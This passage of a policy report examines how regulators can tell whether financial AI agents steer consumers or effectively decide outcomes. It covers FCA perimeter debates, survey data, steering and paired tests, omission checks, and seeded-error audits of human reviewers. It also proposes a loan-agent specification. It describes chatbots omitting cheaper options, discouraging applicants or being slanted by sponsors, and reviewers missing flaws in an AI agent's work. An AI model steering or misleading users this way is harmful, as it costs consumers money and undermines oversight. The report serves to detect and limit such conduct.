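If Owen asks ChatGPT instead, he may get the third kind of answer, with a named fund and an amount. But OpenAI has no duty under the FCA's rules to make sure the fund suits him, and he can't go to the Ombudsman if it doesn't. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, a statement from August 2026, explains that general-purpose chatbots fall outside its rules because companies don't set them up to give financial advice. The rules probably would cover a tool that a company deploys specifically to give it. Owen's protection therefore depends on what the company built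 the tool for, even if the advice is identical.

### The consultant role

In July 2026, Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, published a review, commissioned by the FCA's board, of how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) describes five roles a person can have when using AI, ordered from most control to least.

| Role of the person | What happens | Example from the review |
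|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person uses AI as a tool | AI summarises a product's terms |
| Collaborator | The person and AI plan and act together | They compare savings products |
| Consultant | AI recommends and the person decides | AI builds a plan for switching products and asks for preferences |
| Approver | AI prepares an action and the person authorises it | AI fills in an application |
| Observer | AI acts within limits and the person monitors it | AI carries out agreed actions and keeps a log |

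The name "consultant" is confusing because it refers to the human, even though the AI gives the advice. Mills also describes the role in two ways. In his summary, the AI recommends and the human decides, while in his diagram, the AI leads and the human gives guidance. The first describes an advisory agent, and in the second Mills comes close to admitting that the agent decides.

Mills concludes that most rules still work well when people act as consultants and come under strain only when people become approvers or observers. These rules include the Consumer Duty and the regime that makes senior managers personally accountable for their part of a firm. The exceptions include the advice boundary and the regulatory perimeter, which is the set of activities that require the FCA's authorisation. Mills expects problems with these as soon as AI makes personal recommendations, because the recommendations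 may resemble regulated advice but come from companies outside the perimeter.

Mills seems too confident in the other rules, because the chatbot in the fund experiment determined most investors' choices just by making recommendations. He lists over-reliance and "weak challenge" among the risks of this role, and cites Shaw and Nave's experiments on people who adopt a machine's wrong answers. A bank's customers have some protection, because the bank can't escape the Consumer Duty just by telling them the choice is theirs, but nobody owes that duty to someone who gets the same recommendation from ChatGPT.

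### What British consumers told the survey

For the review, the polling company Yonder surveyed 5,026 adults with an everyday bank account, which 98 percent of British adults have. It ran the survey online in April 2026 and set quotas for age, region, ethnicity and several other characteristics.

The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* describes current use of AI as mainly assistive. Sixteen percent of people who manage their own money in some way used AI to help with at least one task. Of these, 72 percent had it summarise or explain information. But 61 percent had it suggest what they should do, so most of them have already tried the consultant role.

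Twenty-six percent of all adults thought tools like ChatGPT give reliable financial information or advice, and 36 percent thought they don't. Among people who had used AI for their finances, 57 percent thought it was reliable.

To measure willingness to delegate, Yonder showed each person one of five imaginary services in three versions. The table gives the percentage who would definitely or probably use each version.

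| Group or service | AI recommends | AI acts with permission each time | AI acts alone within set goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 36 | 30 | 20 |
| Adults who have used AI | 48 | 40 | 28 |
| Financially vulnerable adults | 46 | 35 | 28 |
| Insurance service | 46 | 39 | 24 |
| Borrowing service | 35 | 31 | 21 |

In its announcement of the review, the FCA equates the 20 percent with 11 million adults. Only 4 percent, or about 2 million people, said they would definitely use the most independent version. Yonder's descriptions of the services also left out who would pay for them. When Yonder asked about risks, 63 percent of respondents were highly concerned that AI would recommend products that benefit companies rather than customers.

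Among people who had used AI to shop for a product, between 14 percent (car insurance) and 25 percent (credit cards) said they simply followed its suggestion, and between 62 and 80 percent said they compared its advice with other sources. This is encouraging, but people could choose more than one answer, and someone who compares sources may still end up with the product the chatbot suggested. Many investors in the fund experiment chose the suggested fund even though they could see both funds' fees.

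People were less sure about their rights. Yonder asked what they could do if they got investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot and something went wrong. Only 40 percent knew that they had no formal route to complain. Another 21 percent wrongly believed they could make the firm consider a complaint or could go to the Ombudsman, and the rest didn't know. Among people who used AI for their finances, and so were most exposed to bad advice, 41 percent believed they had one of these rights, about twice the share among all adults.

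The FCA found similar confusion in July, when it surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or might buy some within a year. Forty-four percent thought financial information from AI was regulated, and 38 percent thought it was fine to base an investment decision on AI alone.

### Mills's proposal to review the perimeter

Mills is concerned that whoever controls the AI that people consult could influence which products it shows them and in what order. The owner of a general-purpose chatbot could have this influence without clearly carrying out a regulated activity. Mills expects the boundary of regulated activity to become even less clear as AI companies adopt referral fees, paid placement and "preferential routing". Regulated firms complain that they can't offer advice as personal as a chatbot's without taking on duties that the chatbot's owner doesn't have.

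He therefore recommends that the FCA consider reviewing the perimeter within three to six months, or by 6 January 2027 at the latest. The FCA would examine how people use general-purpose chatbots for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and how existing law applies to a conversation, including the test of whether a company gives advice "by way of business". It could then change its guidance, ask the government to extend the perimeter or leave things as they are.

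Mills gives several reasons not to extend the rules immediately. He considers it broadly right to regulate activities rather than technologies, and he found no sign that technology companies want to make financial services a core business. Chatbots also give financial information to people who wouldn't go to an adviser. He wants any intervention to respond to evidence of harm, market distortion or companies exploiting gaps in the rules, and he hopes clearer guidance can solve some problems without a new law.

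The FCA also can't extend its own perimeter, because that decision belongs to the government and Parliament. If the evidence justified it, the Treasury could use a newer power, the Designated Activities Regime, to bring a specific activity under FCA rules without requiring the company to seek full authorisation.

### ChatGPT and the sale of insurance

The perimeter came up again on 2 September, when a House of Lords committee questioned David Geale, an FCA executive director. According to Insurance Post's *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*, one peer pointed out that ChatGPT was taking over some of the work of price comparison websites, which the FCA regulates. Geale replied that people can complete a purchase through comparison sites, which earn money from it, whereas "you can't execute through the AI". He agreed that the line became blurry with recommendations, and said the FCA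 needed to monitor developments very closely.

His distinction makes sense for deciding who is responsible for a sale, but it doesn't help much in identifying who influenced the choice. If ChatGPT tells a driver that one policy suits her best and she buys it on the insurer's website, the recommendation may have determined her choice before any transaction. If ChatGPT failed to mention an exclusion, she may find out only when the insurer refuses her claim. The distinction also may not last, since Experian already offers loan shopping inside ChatGPT and Geale expected that AI agents might become able to complete purchases.

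A week later, the FCA was considering a review of whether its perimeter needed to expand (Hughes, 2026, *FCA weighs AI challenge as ChatGPT reshapes insurance distribution*). In October, it published *AI in financial services* (FCA, 2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice from its work with industry. These may help a bank or insurer that runs its own assistant, but they don't bring anyone new under the rules. The same month, FCA board member Jessica Rusu said that the boundary between regulated and unregulated advice from AI tools was becoming blurred (Professional Adviser, 2026, *FCA*). The Lords committee finished its inquiry into travel and home insurance and told the FCA that it "must go further" (McGee, 2026, *House of Lords criticises the FCA, saying it ‘must go further’*).

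### The case for restraint

Without a chatbot, most people would realistically get no financial advice. Only about 9 percent of British adults get regulated financial advice in a given year, and about £300 billion sits in accounts that pay little interest. If OpenAI had to meet an adviser's duties whenever someone mentioned a pension, it might stop ChatGPT from discussing pensions, and Owen would probably leave his £30,000 where it is.

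The advice also seems fairly good. Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans to write the messages they would send to a chatbot about spending and investing. They simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's replies throughout their adult lives, with realistic wages, job losses and market returns. Nearly all of the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, whereas many of the real participants, at all ages, had saved very little. Nearly all of the simulated people also owned shares, and they invested mostly in diversified funds rather than individual companies or cryptocurrency.

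GPT-5.2 mistakenly advised people to cut their spending sharply after losing a job, even when they had enough savings, and to spend too little in retirement. Its advice also depended on how people asked. Messages from people with high financial literacy led to about 5 percent more wealth at age 60 than messages from people with low financial literacy.

The results are still good evidence for leaving ordinary investment advice alone, but they don't extend to everything people ask a chatbot. The simulation leaves out insurance, housing and managing debt, and it assumes that people follow the advice for decades. Most importantly, nobody had told GPT-5.2 to promote a product, so the study can't show what would happen if a fund company paid for recommendations.

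### The case for early action

The main problem with waiting for evidence of harm is that much of it may never reach the FCA. One of its directors told the Lords that poor understanding of insurance can show up in complaints to the Ombudsman. But people can't complain to the Ombudsman about ChatGPT, and someone who never heard about a better product has no reason to complain. The FCA could see few complaints even if chatbots were causing a lot of harm. Geale also said that the FCA can impose requirements only on regulated firms, so it may have to rely on AI companies to volunteer their data.

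General-purpose chatbots have already done some harm. Debt advisers told Mills about clients who had first asked one and got incorrect information. The advisers then had to persuade these clients to change course, which is difficult because false information can keep influencing people after someone corrects it. Mills gives no number of cases, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

Others doubt that the FCA needs new powers. The FCA's view is that users of general-purpose AI don't receive regulated advice. The solicitor Gareth Fatchett argues that this view "deserves serious scrutiny", though he accepts that there are real legal complications (Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*). If he is right, some chatbots may already be breaking the existing rules. MPs have also warned that regulators' current approach to AI risks "serious harm",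 as MoneyAge's *Treasury Committee warns current approach to AI risks ‘serious harm’* reports. However, the evidence they cited on credit and insurance claims concerned financial firms' own AI, so it is a weaker argument for regulating ChatGPT.

The two cases conflict less if rules start with payments rather than advice. Referral fees give AI companies a reason to have their chatbots promote products, and chatbots in the experiments steered people most when promoting products. The consumer group Which? made a similar distinction in its response to the review, supporting AI tools designed for consumers' benefit but warning against "exploitative personalisation". The Treasury could use the Designated Activities Regime to set rules for paid financial recommendations by chatbots and leave unpaid ones alone. This would be easier before AI companies come to depend on the fees.

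### New York's request for information

New York is at an earlier stage than Britain. In early December 2026, its Department of Financial Services asked companies how they use AI agents that deal with consumers, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026). It also asked about the benefits, the risks, and the safeguards companies could adopt. Kaitlin Asrow, who heads the department, said the answers would inform its future policy.

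The request is usefully broader than the FCA's October examples because it covers AI developers as well as banks and insurers. The department has already noticed that consumers use agents to find products and compare prices, which is where Mills expects trouble with the regulatory perimeter. The request's questions fall under four headings: uses, benefits and risks; data and training; agents' actions and controls; and cybersecurity. Companies could explain how an agent chooses what to recommend under the first heading, but no heading specifically covers it, so agents that only recommend could easily get less attention than those that move money.

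## How to detect that an agent is deciding outcomes

Regulators who ask companies how their AI agents influence customers also need ways to check the answers. They could start with chat logs. *From Information to Delegation* (Bilal, Giovagnini et al., 2026) analysed about 1.5 million prompts that 6,304 people in the United States and India sent to ChatGPT and Gemini between August and October 2025.

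### What people ask an AI to do

Bilal and colleagues split the prompts into conversations about one topic each, picked out those about financial products and services, and trained a model to label what the person wanted. "Inform" means the person wanted facts or an explanation, "shape" means they wanted analysis or a recommendation, and "act" means they wanted something carried out, such as a bank transfer. The table shows the percentage of finance conversations with each label. A conversation can have several labels, so the columns add up to more than 100.

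| Label | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | 63.5 | 72.1 |
| Shape | 58.6 | 49.7 |
| Act | 0.3 | 0.1 |

About 34 percent of the American finance conversations concerned banking and credit, 14 percent benefits and public aid, and 7.5 percent insurance.

These figures are rough. The model that found the finance conversations was right 96.5 percent of the time, but the one that labelled them scored only 70.6 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. Real requests to act were so rare that the researchers had another AI model write most of the training examples for that label. The people in the sample had volunteered to share their chats for money, and most were young, with 58 percent of the Americans and 89 percent of the Indians between 18 and 34.

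The labels also describe what people ask for, not what they do with the answer. The most common "shape" request in the United States was for help with a problem, such as a double charge, which may not involve choosing anything. The answer to an "inform" request can still settle an outcome. Ruth only asked whether she qualified for Medicaid, but the answer left out food assistance. Bilal and colleagues' conclusion that AI is "already influencing consumer financial judgement at scale" is probably true, but data on requests can't establish it.

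To see whether people follow advice, a researcher needs to know what they wanted beforehand. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, participants chose a pension portfolio, then saw an AI's recommendation and could revise their choice. A bank could similarly ask customers which loan they are leaning towards before its assistant replies. This may understate the assistant's influence, because people who have just stated a preference may be reluctant to drop it, and it doesn't work for customers who don't know the options yet. (Asking people how convincing they found the advice is no substitute, as the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues showed.)

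### Calculating the steering effect

Varying the advice at random avoids both problems. If an agent favours option A with some people and option B with others, the steering effect is

$$S = P(A \mid \text{agent favours } A) - P(A \mid \text{agent favours } B)$$

This doesn't require a group that gets no advice, but such a group shows how much of the effect comes from each direction. If a share $p_0$ of that group chooses A, then

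$$S = \left[P(A \mid \text{favours } A) - p_0\right] + \left[p_0 - P(A \mid \text{favours } B)\right]$$

In the index-fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, the two parts are 23.6 and 29.3 percentage points, so the steering effect is 23.6 + 29.3 = 52.9 points. (Subtracting the rounded shares for the two groups gives 52.8.)

A bank can measure how much its assistant steers customers by randomising which of two loans it favours when both suit the customer equally well. It shouldn't promote a bad loan to real customers as a test, but it can try one on paid volunteers with experimental money. With 1,000 volunteers in each group, a steering effect of 25 percentage points would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 points either way.

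### Paired tests

A consumer group can change what the customer says to a bank's agent, though it usually can't change what the agent recommends. It can therefore run a paired test, which compares two conversations that are identical except for one detail.

Suppose a tester asks a lender's agent about a £2,000 loan in 500 conversations, then repeats all 500 with an extra sentence that signals a low income. The agent mentions the cheapest option in 92 percent of the neutral conversations and 74 percent of the others. The gap is 18 points, with a 95 percent interval of

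$$0.18 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{500} + \frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{500}} = 0.18 \pm 0.045$$

or about 13.5 to 22.5 points. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for a gap that large. It is also in the wrong direction, since people on low incomes have the most need of the cheapest loan. (The formula treats the two sets of conversations as separate samples. Comparing each conversation with its own twin usually gives a narrower interval.)

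An agent may also give different answers to the same question. The interval accounts for this variation, but a tester who counts the pairs that differ needs to know how many would differ because of this variation alone.

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model's advice changes when the same odds are worded differently. It tested seven models on 240 scenarios about money, health, education or careers, and legal matters. In one, the user is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. Some prompts gave a 60 percent chance of a good outcome, and others gave the equivalent 40 percent chance of not getting one. The models had to answer yes, no or uncertain, and the answer changed with the wording in 32.4 percent of cases. Nearly all of these changes were to or from "uncertain", and only 0.63 percent of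 cases switched between yes and no.

In a smaller test with three of the models, answers differed 34.3 percent of the time when the wording changed and 7.1 percent of the time when it didn't. Stating both probabilities in the prompt reduced the 34.3 percent rate to about 6.7 percent. These results combine all four subjects, so the effect on financial advice alone could be larger or smaller. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

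A national survey asked American households in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, and 41 percent chose a different answer the second time. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the profiles of 800 of these households and changed only that answer. When the two answers differed, the recommended share of savings in stocks moved by an average of 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. When they repeated the same prompt, it moved by 0.6 to 4.2 points.

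This shows that a single, rather unreliable answer can determine much of the advice. It doesn't show that the models were wrong, because advice should depend on how much risk someone will accept. Bakshi and colleagues looked only at recommendations, not at whether anyone lost money.

A person's identity can change the advice too. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) compared the advice GPT-4o gave to invented Indian men and women who were otherwise identical. The model more often steered women towards cautious saving and men towards investing and starting businesses.

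The evidence on religion is weaker. In *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (Khan, Umer and colleagues, 2026), free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok wrote 432 emails from a financial adviser to a client about shares, a house or life insurance. Only 12 to 18 percent of the emails had no religious framing. But the prompts named a religion for the adviser, the client or both in 15 of the 16 pairings, which invites that kind of language. The study measured wording and tone, not whether the recommendation changed. More worryingly, when the prompt didn't mention the client's religion, the email drew on the adviser's faith in 21 of 27 combinations of religion, model and product.

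A paired test can also miss most of a difference between groups. When Choukhmane and colleagues added gender labels to people's prompts, the labels explained only a third of the gap between men and women in GPT-5.2's advice on stock funds. The other two thirds came from differences in what men and women wrote, which a test that changes only the label would miss. Race labels made essentially no difference.

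### Checking for omissions

If an agent never mentions the hardship loan to anyone, a paired test finds no gap. To detect the omission, an evaluator has to list everything each test customer could get, along with total costs and rights such as an appeal, before reading the conversation. The list shouldn't come from the documents the agent searches, because the agent may have left out the loan because those documents are missing a page.

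The list should include more than the name of each option. For Dana, it would have nine items: the names of three loans, the total cost of each and how to apply for each. Her assistant named two loans, gave no totals and linked to one application form, so it covered three of the nine. The evaluator can also calculate how much the omission could cost a customer. Even a careful customer who chose the cheaper of the two plans would have paid £288 more than with the hardship loan.

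An agent doesn't need to cover the whole list in every conversation, since longer worksheets and notices made people less likely to claim the credit in the California tax-credit experiment. The evaluator should give the most weight to the options that would save or pay the person the most.

### Following people to the final outcome

A routing check tracks where the agent sends people and what they end up with. Suppose 1,000 people who qualify for rent assistance ask a public agency's AI agent about it.

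| Where the agent sends them | People | Applied | Received help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application form | 600 | 450 | 405 |
| Phone adviser | 100 | 80 | 72 |
| Nowhere | 300 | 30 | 27 |
| Total | 1,000 | 560 | 504 |

If the agency counts only applications, its approval rate will be 90 percent on every route, so the agent will seem to make no difference. But 496 people who qualified got no help, and 440 of them never applied. Only 9 percent of the people the agent sent nowhere received help.

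Some of those 300 people may have been less interested to begin with. To measure how much the routing matters, the agency could send a random half of such people to the form, much as Pennsylvania's two letters gave people different phone numbers. It also has to find out which people who never applied would have qualified, either by checking other government records or by phoning a sample of them.

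Counting appeals and complaints won't fill this gap. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that people may stay silent because they don't know the procedure or fear that objecting will count against them.

### Override rates and seeded errors

When an agent advises staff, the organisation can also check the reviewers. Suppose the agent is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, and the reviewer changes a share $d$ of its wrong recommendations and a share $f$ of its right ones. The override rate is then

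$$o = e\,d + (1-e)\,f$$

Clerks in the Polish job centres reportedly changed 0.58 percent of the program's profiles. If they never changed a correct profile, the program might have been wrong 0.58 percent of the time and the clerks might have caught every error, or it might have been wrong 20 percent of the time and the clerks might have caught fewer than 3 percent of the errors.

A high override rate also isn't enough to show whether an agent is deciding outcomes. When the German bankers disagreed with the AI, they did no better than chance. Evidence that reviewers are actively checking the work isn't enough either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who supervised an AI coding agent. They ran tests and inspected its work, but often didn't run the test that would have exposed a hidden defect. They felt about equally confident on every task, although they caught many more defects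 on some than on others.

Seeded errors measure checking more directly. A seeded error is a known wrong recommendation that the organisation plants to see whether the reviewer catches it. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is an estimate of $d$, and known correct recommendations give an estimate of $f$. The organisation can then work out how often the agent is wrong:

$$e = \frac{o-f}{d-f}$$

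Suppose reviewers override 2 percent of recommendations, never change a correct one, and catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones. If they catch 40 percent of planted errors, the agent is wrong in about 5 percent of cases, and reviewers miss errors in 3 percent of all cases. If they catch 95 percent, the agent is wrong in about 2.1 percent of cases, and reviewers miss errors in about 0.1 percent.

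Planting errors works as a test only if they are about as hard to spot as real ones. Airport security has the same difficulty. Software at many airports adds images of weapons and other banned items to X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice them, but the images don't always look realistic.

Planting errors in an AI's suggestions can reveal how much people defer to it. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. An override rate would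 not have shown how much the drop in accuracy depended on experience, though these figures may not carry over to hospitals, let alone benefits offices.

An organisation should plant omissions as well as false statements, for example by giving a caseworker a summary of Ruth's file that doesn't mention food assistance. It should also count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately, since reviewers may check one kind of recommendation more carefully than the other.

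### Planting errors without hurting anyone

A planted error in a live benefits case could cost the claimant money if the reviewer misses it. The organisation could correct the file after the review and before the decision takes effect, but this delays the claim, and the correction might fail.

Regulators support this kind of test, within limits. *Human review*, from the British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an optional way to check that reviewers make a real contribution. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, is more cautious. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends planting simulated problems regularly, but only when this doesn't affect members of the public or make staff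 perform worse. It also recommends tracking how many errors staff detect alongside how often they override the system, and sometimes having staff decide cases without the system.

Closed cases are usually the better source of test cases. An organisation can take old files, remove the names, change the dates and put them in the normal queue with a wrong recommendation attached. Independent experts should first decide each case again, because the agent may have influenced the original decision. One planted case per working day gives about 100 in five months. If a reviewer catches 40 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for the catch rate is roughly 30 to 50 percent.

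Staff should know that some cases are tests, but not which ones. Knowing this may make them more careful than usual, which is good for claimants, but the results may not hold once the tests stop. If managers punish every missed error, staff will probably learn to override the agent more often, whether or not it is wrong. The EDPS advises organisations to respond to failures by reviewing the system instead of looking for someone to blame.

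These tests don't suit customers, because a planted error would harm the customers themselves. Paid volunteers in an experiment are the closest safe substitute.

### Blind spots and access to data

| Method | What it can miss | Who can carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | Whether anyone followed the advice | The AI company or operator |
| Steering experiment | Options that the experiment didn't include | The operator, or researchers with a similar agent |
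| Paired test | Anything the agent does to everyone | Anyone who can use the agent |
| Omission check | Whether people would have taken the missing option | Anyone who can use the agent and has a full list |
| Routing check | The cause of a difference, unless the routes are random | Whoever can link chats to outcomes |
| Override rate | Errors that reviewers let through | The reviewers' employer |
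| Seeded errors | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant | The reviewers' employer |

A bank that runs its own assistant has records of the conversations, applications and loans, so it could use all of these methods. For a general-purpose chatbot, the AI company has the conversations but the lender or agency has the outcomes, and usually neither can link the two. A regulator could ask volunteers for both. Bilal and colleagues have shown that thousands of people will share their chat histories for payment, and some of them might also share records of what they bought or claimed.

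### When the evidence is strong enough

An operator may wrongly describe its agent as an adviser. According to Inside Privacy, many British employers told the ICO that their automated recruitment tools only supported human decisions, but the regulator's evidence suggested there was often no meaningful human involvement.

To call an agent the de facto decision maker, an evaluator needs evidence for both parts of the practical test. The first is that a different answer from the agent would have changed a large share of outcomes. A steering experiment or randomised routes can show this for customers, and seeded errors can show it for staff. The second is that the people involved were unlikely to notice. For customers, the evidence could be an omission check that finds better options missing, combined with a low rate of switching or complaints among those who were worse off. For staff, it would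 be a low detection rate for seeded errors. A low override rate, a high approval rate or a large number of "shape" requests is a reason to run these tests, but does not by itself show that the agent is the de facto decision maker.

There is no natural threshold above which a steering effect counts as deciding outcomes. A 5-point effect on which of two similar savings accounts people open hardly matters, but the same effect on who claims a benefit could cost thousands of people their income. An evaluator should therefore report how many outcomes the agent changed and what they were worth, alongside any verdict.

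An agent can also decide outcomes for some groups of people while only advising on others. In an ICO case study about hiring, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green, and the manager can see all of their answers. The manager studies the green candidates but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated decisions, even though the manager was trained to review every score. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of the ICO's draft guidance, occasional spot checks would not be enough, because a person has to assess every decision. A benefits agent could likewise advise on the claims it recommends approving but effectively decide the ones it recommends refusing, a difference that an average over all its cases would hide.

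## How to limit steering: mortgage rules applied to an advisory agent

Once tests show that an agent steers people, somebody has to limit the steering. American mortgage law is a useful model because it already limits mortgage brokers, who are in a similar position. A broker doesn't lend the money or make the borrower's choice, but usually knows far more about the loans than the borrower does. The rules cover only loans secured on a home, so they wouldn't apply to Dana's boiler loan, but most of their ideas carry over.

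### The ban on steering borrowers to better-paid loans

Before 2011, lenders often paid brokers more for arranging a loan with a higher interest rate. Suppose a borrower qualifies for a 30-year loan of $200,000 at 6 percent, and the lender pays the broker an extra $4,000 if the borrower takes it at 6.5 percent. The borrower then pays about $65 more a month, or $23,400 over the full term. Brokers could defend this practice because some borrowers with little cash accepted a higher rate in return for lower upfront fees. But a borrower who never saw the lower rate couldn't know whether she was making that trade.

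The Federal Reserve, which wrote these rules at the time, restricted such payments in *Truth in Lending* (2010). Congress put similar limits into the Dodd-Frank Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over the rules in 2011 and implemented Congress's limits in *Loan Originator Compensation Requirements under the Truth in Lending Act (Regulation Z)*.

Mortgage rules limit both how loan originators (brokers or loan officers) are paid and which loans they recommend. The Federal Reserve's *Compliance Guide to Small Entities* explains that an originator can't earn more because of any loan term except the amount borrowed. Under section 1026.36(e) of Regulation Z, as reproduced by LegalFix, an originator also may not steer a borrower to a loan because it pays the originator more than other loans the originator "offered or could have offered", unless the loan is in the borrower's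 interest. Because the rule includes loans the originator "could have offered", a broker can't get around it by never mentioning the cheaper loan.

It is hard to prove what is in a borrower's interest, so the rule includes a safe harbour, a set of conditions that protect an originator who meets them. The originator has to look at loans from a significant number of the lenders they regularly work with, normally at least three. For each type of loan that interests the borrower, they then show:

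- the loan with the lowest interest rate
- the loan with the lowest rate and no risky features, such as a penalty for early repayment or a balance that can grow
- the loan with the lowest upfront points and fees.

The borrower has to be likely to qualify for each loan on the list, and one loan can fill more than one place. UWM's *Anti-Steering Disclosure*, a mortgage lender's sample form, has a box for each option.

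The safe harbour is easy to satisfy on paper. Amplify's *Anti-Steering Certification* has the borrower and the originator sign that the borrower saw the options. The signatures don't show whether the borrower saw them before the originator recommended a loan. An originator who has shown the required options can still recommend a different loan. A loan officer who sells only the employer's own loans satisfies the steering ban just by following the pay rule, so a bank's own assistant would probably not have to show anyone a list of options.

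It is hard to tell how much the rule has helped borrowers. It took effect in 2011, after the housing crash had driven out many brokers and most of the riskiest loans, and other mortgage rules followed soon after. A simple comparison of loans before and after 2011 could not separate the rule's effect from those of the other changes.

The CFPB (2012) proposed going further by generally requiring lenders and brokers who quoted a loan with upfront points or fees to also quote one with neither, but the final rule did not include this requirement.

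### The ban on discouraging applicants

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, religion, sex, age or income from public benefits. In 1975, the Federal Reserve added a ban on discouraging people from applying. It considered the ban "necessary to protect applicants against discriminatory acts occurring before an application is initiated". The ban, section 1002.4(b) of Regulation B, is the closest American lending law comes to prohibiting what happened to Lukas, whose bank's chatbot talked him out of applying.

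The best-known test of the ban on discouragement involved Townstone Financial, a small mortgage company in Chicago. The CFPB sued it in 2020 over remarks on its radio show about crime in mostly Black areas, which the bureau believed would discourage Black people from applying. Townstone argued that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects only people who have applied. A trial judge agreed, but in 2024 an appeals court held that the ban was consistent with the act. Townstone settled for $105,000. In 2025, the bureau, under new leadership, asked the judge to undo the settlement, and the judge refused.

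The bureau then narrowed the ban itself. It proposed the change in November 2025, received about 64,500 comments and adopted the text unchanged in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July 2026.

| | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Who hears the statement | Applicants or prospective applicants | People at whom the lender directs it |
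| Its effect | Would discourage a reasonable person from applying | Would make a reasonable person expect refusal or worse terms |
| The lender's knowledge | Not mentioned | The lender knows or should know of this effect |

In both versions, the statement must concern a protected ground. The new official commentary also lists supporting local police and advising someone to check a neighbourhood's crime statistics as examples of lawful statements. The Townstone case concerned similar statements.

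The ban still covers some things a chatbot might do. The CFPB's examples of illegal statements include telling someone not to bother applying after he mentions that he is retired, and an interview script that discourages applications on a protected ground. An operator's instructions to a chatbot are much like a script. An American bank's chatbot would probably break the rule if it told Dana that the bank usually turns down people on disability benefits.

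It could legally discourage Lukas, because missed payments are not a protected ground. The rule also defines a statement as words or images, so an agent that never mentions a loan to retired people isn't making a statement, though it could still be discriminating illegally if it does this because they are retired. The requirement that the lender knew or should have known is also awkward, because a bank may not know what its chatbot told a particular customer, although it could find out fairly cheaply by running paired tests.

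The bureau also removed the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be illegal if it hit one group much harder without good reason. NCLC, a consumer law organisation, objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that this breaks with 50 years of consistent legal authority. The law firm Steptoe expects state enforcement and private lawsuits to fill some of the gap. Its *CFPB finalizes rule narrowing fair lending regulations* cites a Massachusetts settlement with a student lender that arose partly from the lender's use of AI models.

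### A specification for a loan agent

These rules suggest five limits on an agent that discusses loans.

1. Before the agent recommends anything, separate software shows the loan with the lowest total cost, the loan with the lowest monthly payment, and the cheapest loan without risky features. It also shows any hardship loan the customer may qualify for.
2. The loans appear in order of total cost, cheapest first, and the page states this rule.
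3. The agent has no access to commissions, profit margins or sales targets. Its instructions don't name products to promote, and the operator doesn't tune it on which loans people take.
4. Every loan comes with its monthly payment, number of payments, fees, total cost and the time until the money arrives.
5. The agent doesn't predict a refusal unless it quotes the bank's actual criterion and offers a way to apply in the same reply.

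The first limit adapts the mortgage safe harbour. The software should select the options from a full list of the bank's products, because the agent could leave out the same loan as before if it chose them itself.

The third replaces the rule on pay. An AI agent doesn't earn a commission, but tuning it on sales can have the same effect, even if it is never given a profit figure. Hiding the commission is also not enough by itself, because a sponsor's name in the instructions may slant the advice, as Wu and colleagues' flight tests suggested.

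The fifth goes further than American law by covering discouragement on any ground. It would have required the chatbot to look up the bank's actual limit, which was three missed payments, before warning Lukas about his two.

### Dana's conversation under the specification

Suppose Dana's bank adopts these limits. She types the same message as before. Above the agent's reply, the software shows this table.

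| Loan | Monthly payment | Payments | Total cost | Money arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardship loan | £125 | 24 | £3,000 | In about three days |
| Two-year plan | £137 | 24 | £3,288 | Today |
| Five-year plan | £70 | 60 | £4,200 | Today |

The agent explains that the cheapest loan comes first and that her benefit may qualify her for it, but only the hardship team can confirm this. It offers to arrange a call with the team or open the form for either of the other loans.

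Dana asks about the £70 payments. The agent replies that for the first two years, the five-year plan would leave her with £55 more each month than the hardship loan, but that she would then keep paying for three more years and pay £1,200 more in total. When she asks whether the bank turns down people on benefits, the agent lists the conditions for each loan instead of guessing, and tells her she can apply for any of them.

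Dana might still turn down the hardship loan, but this time she knows what she is turning down. If it is January, she may reasonably pay £288 more for the two-year plan to avoid three days without heating.

### How each limit could fail

| Limit | What it stops | What it leaves open | Cost in usefulness | Compliance in form only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required options | Leaving out the cheapest loan | Cheaper loans from other banks | Longer replies | A hardship loan with conditions almost nobody meets |
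| Fixed order | Putting the most profitable loan first | Persuasive wording under the list | The first loan may not suit the customer | Moving costs into charges that the total excludes |
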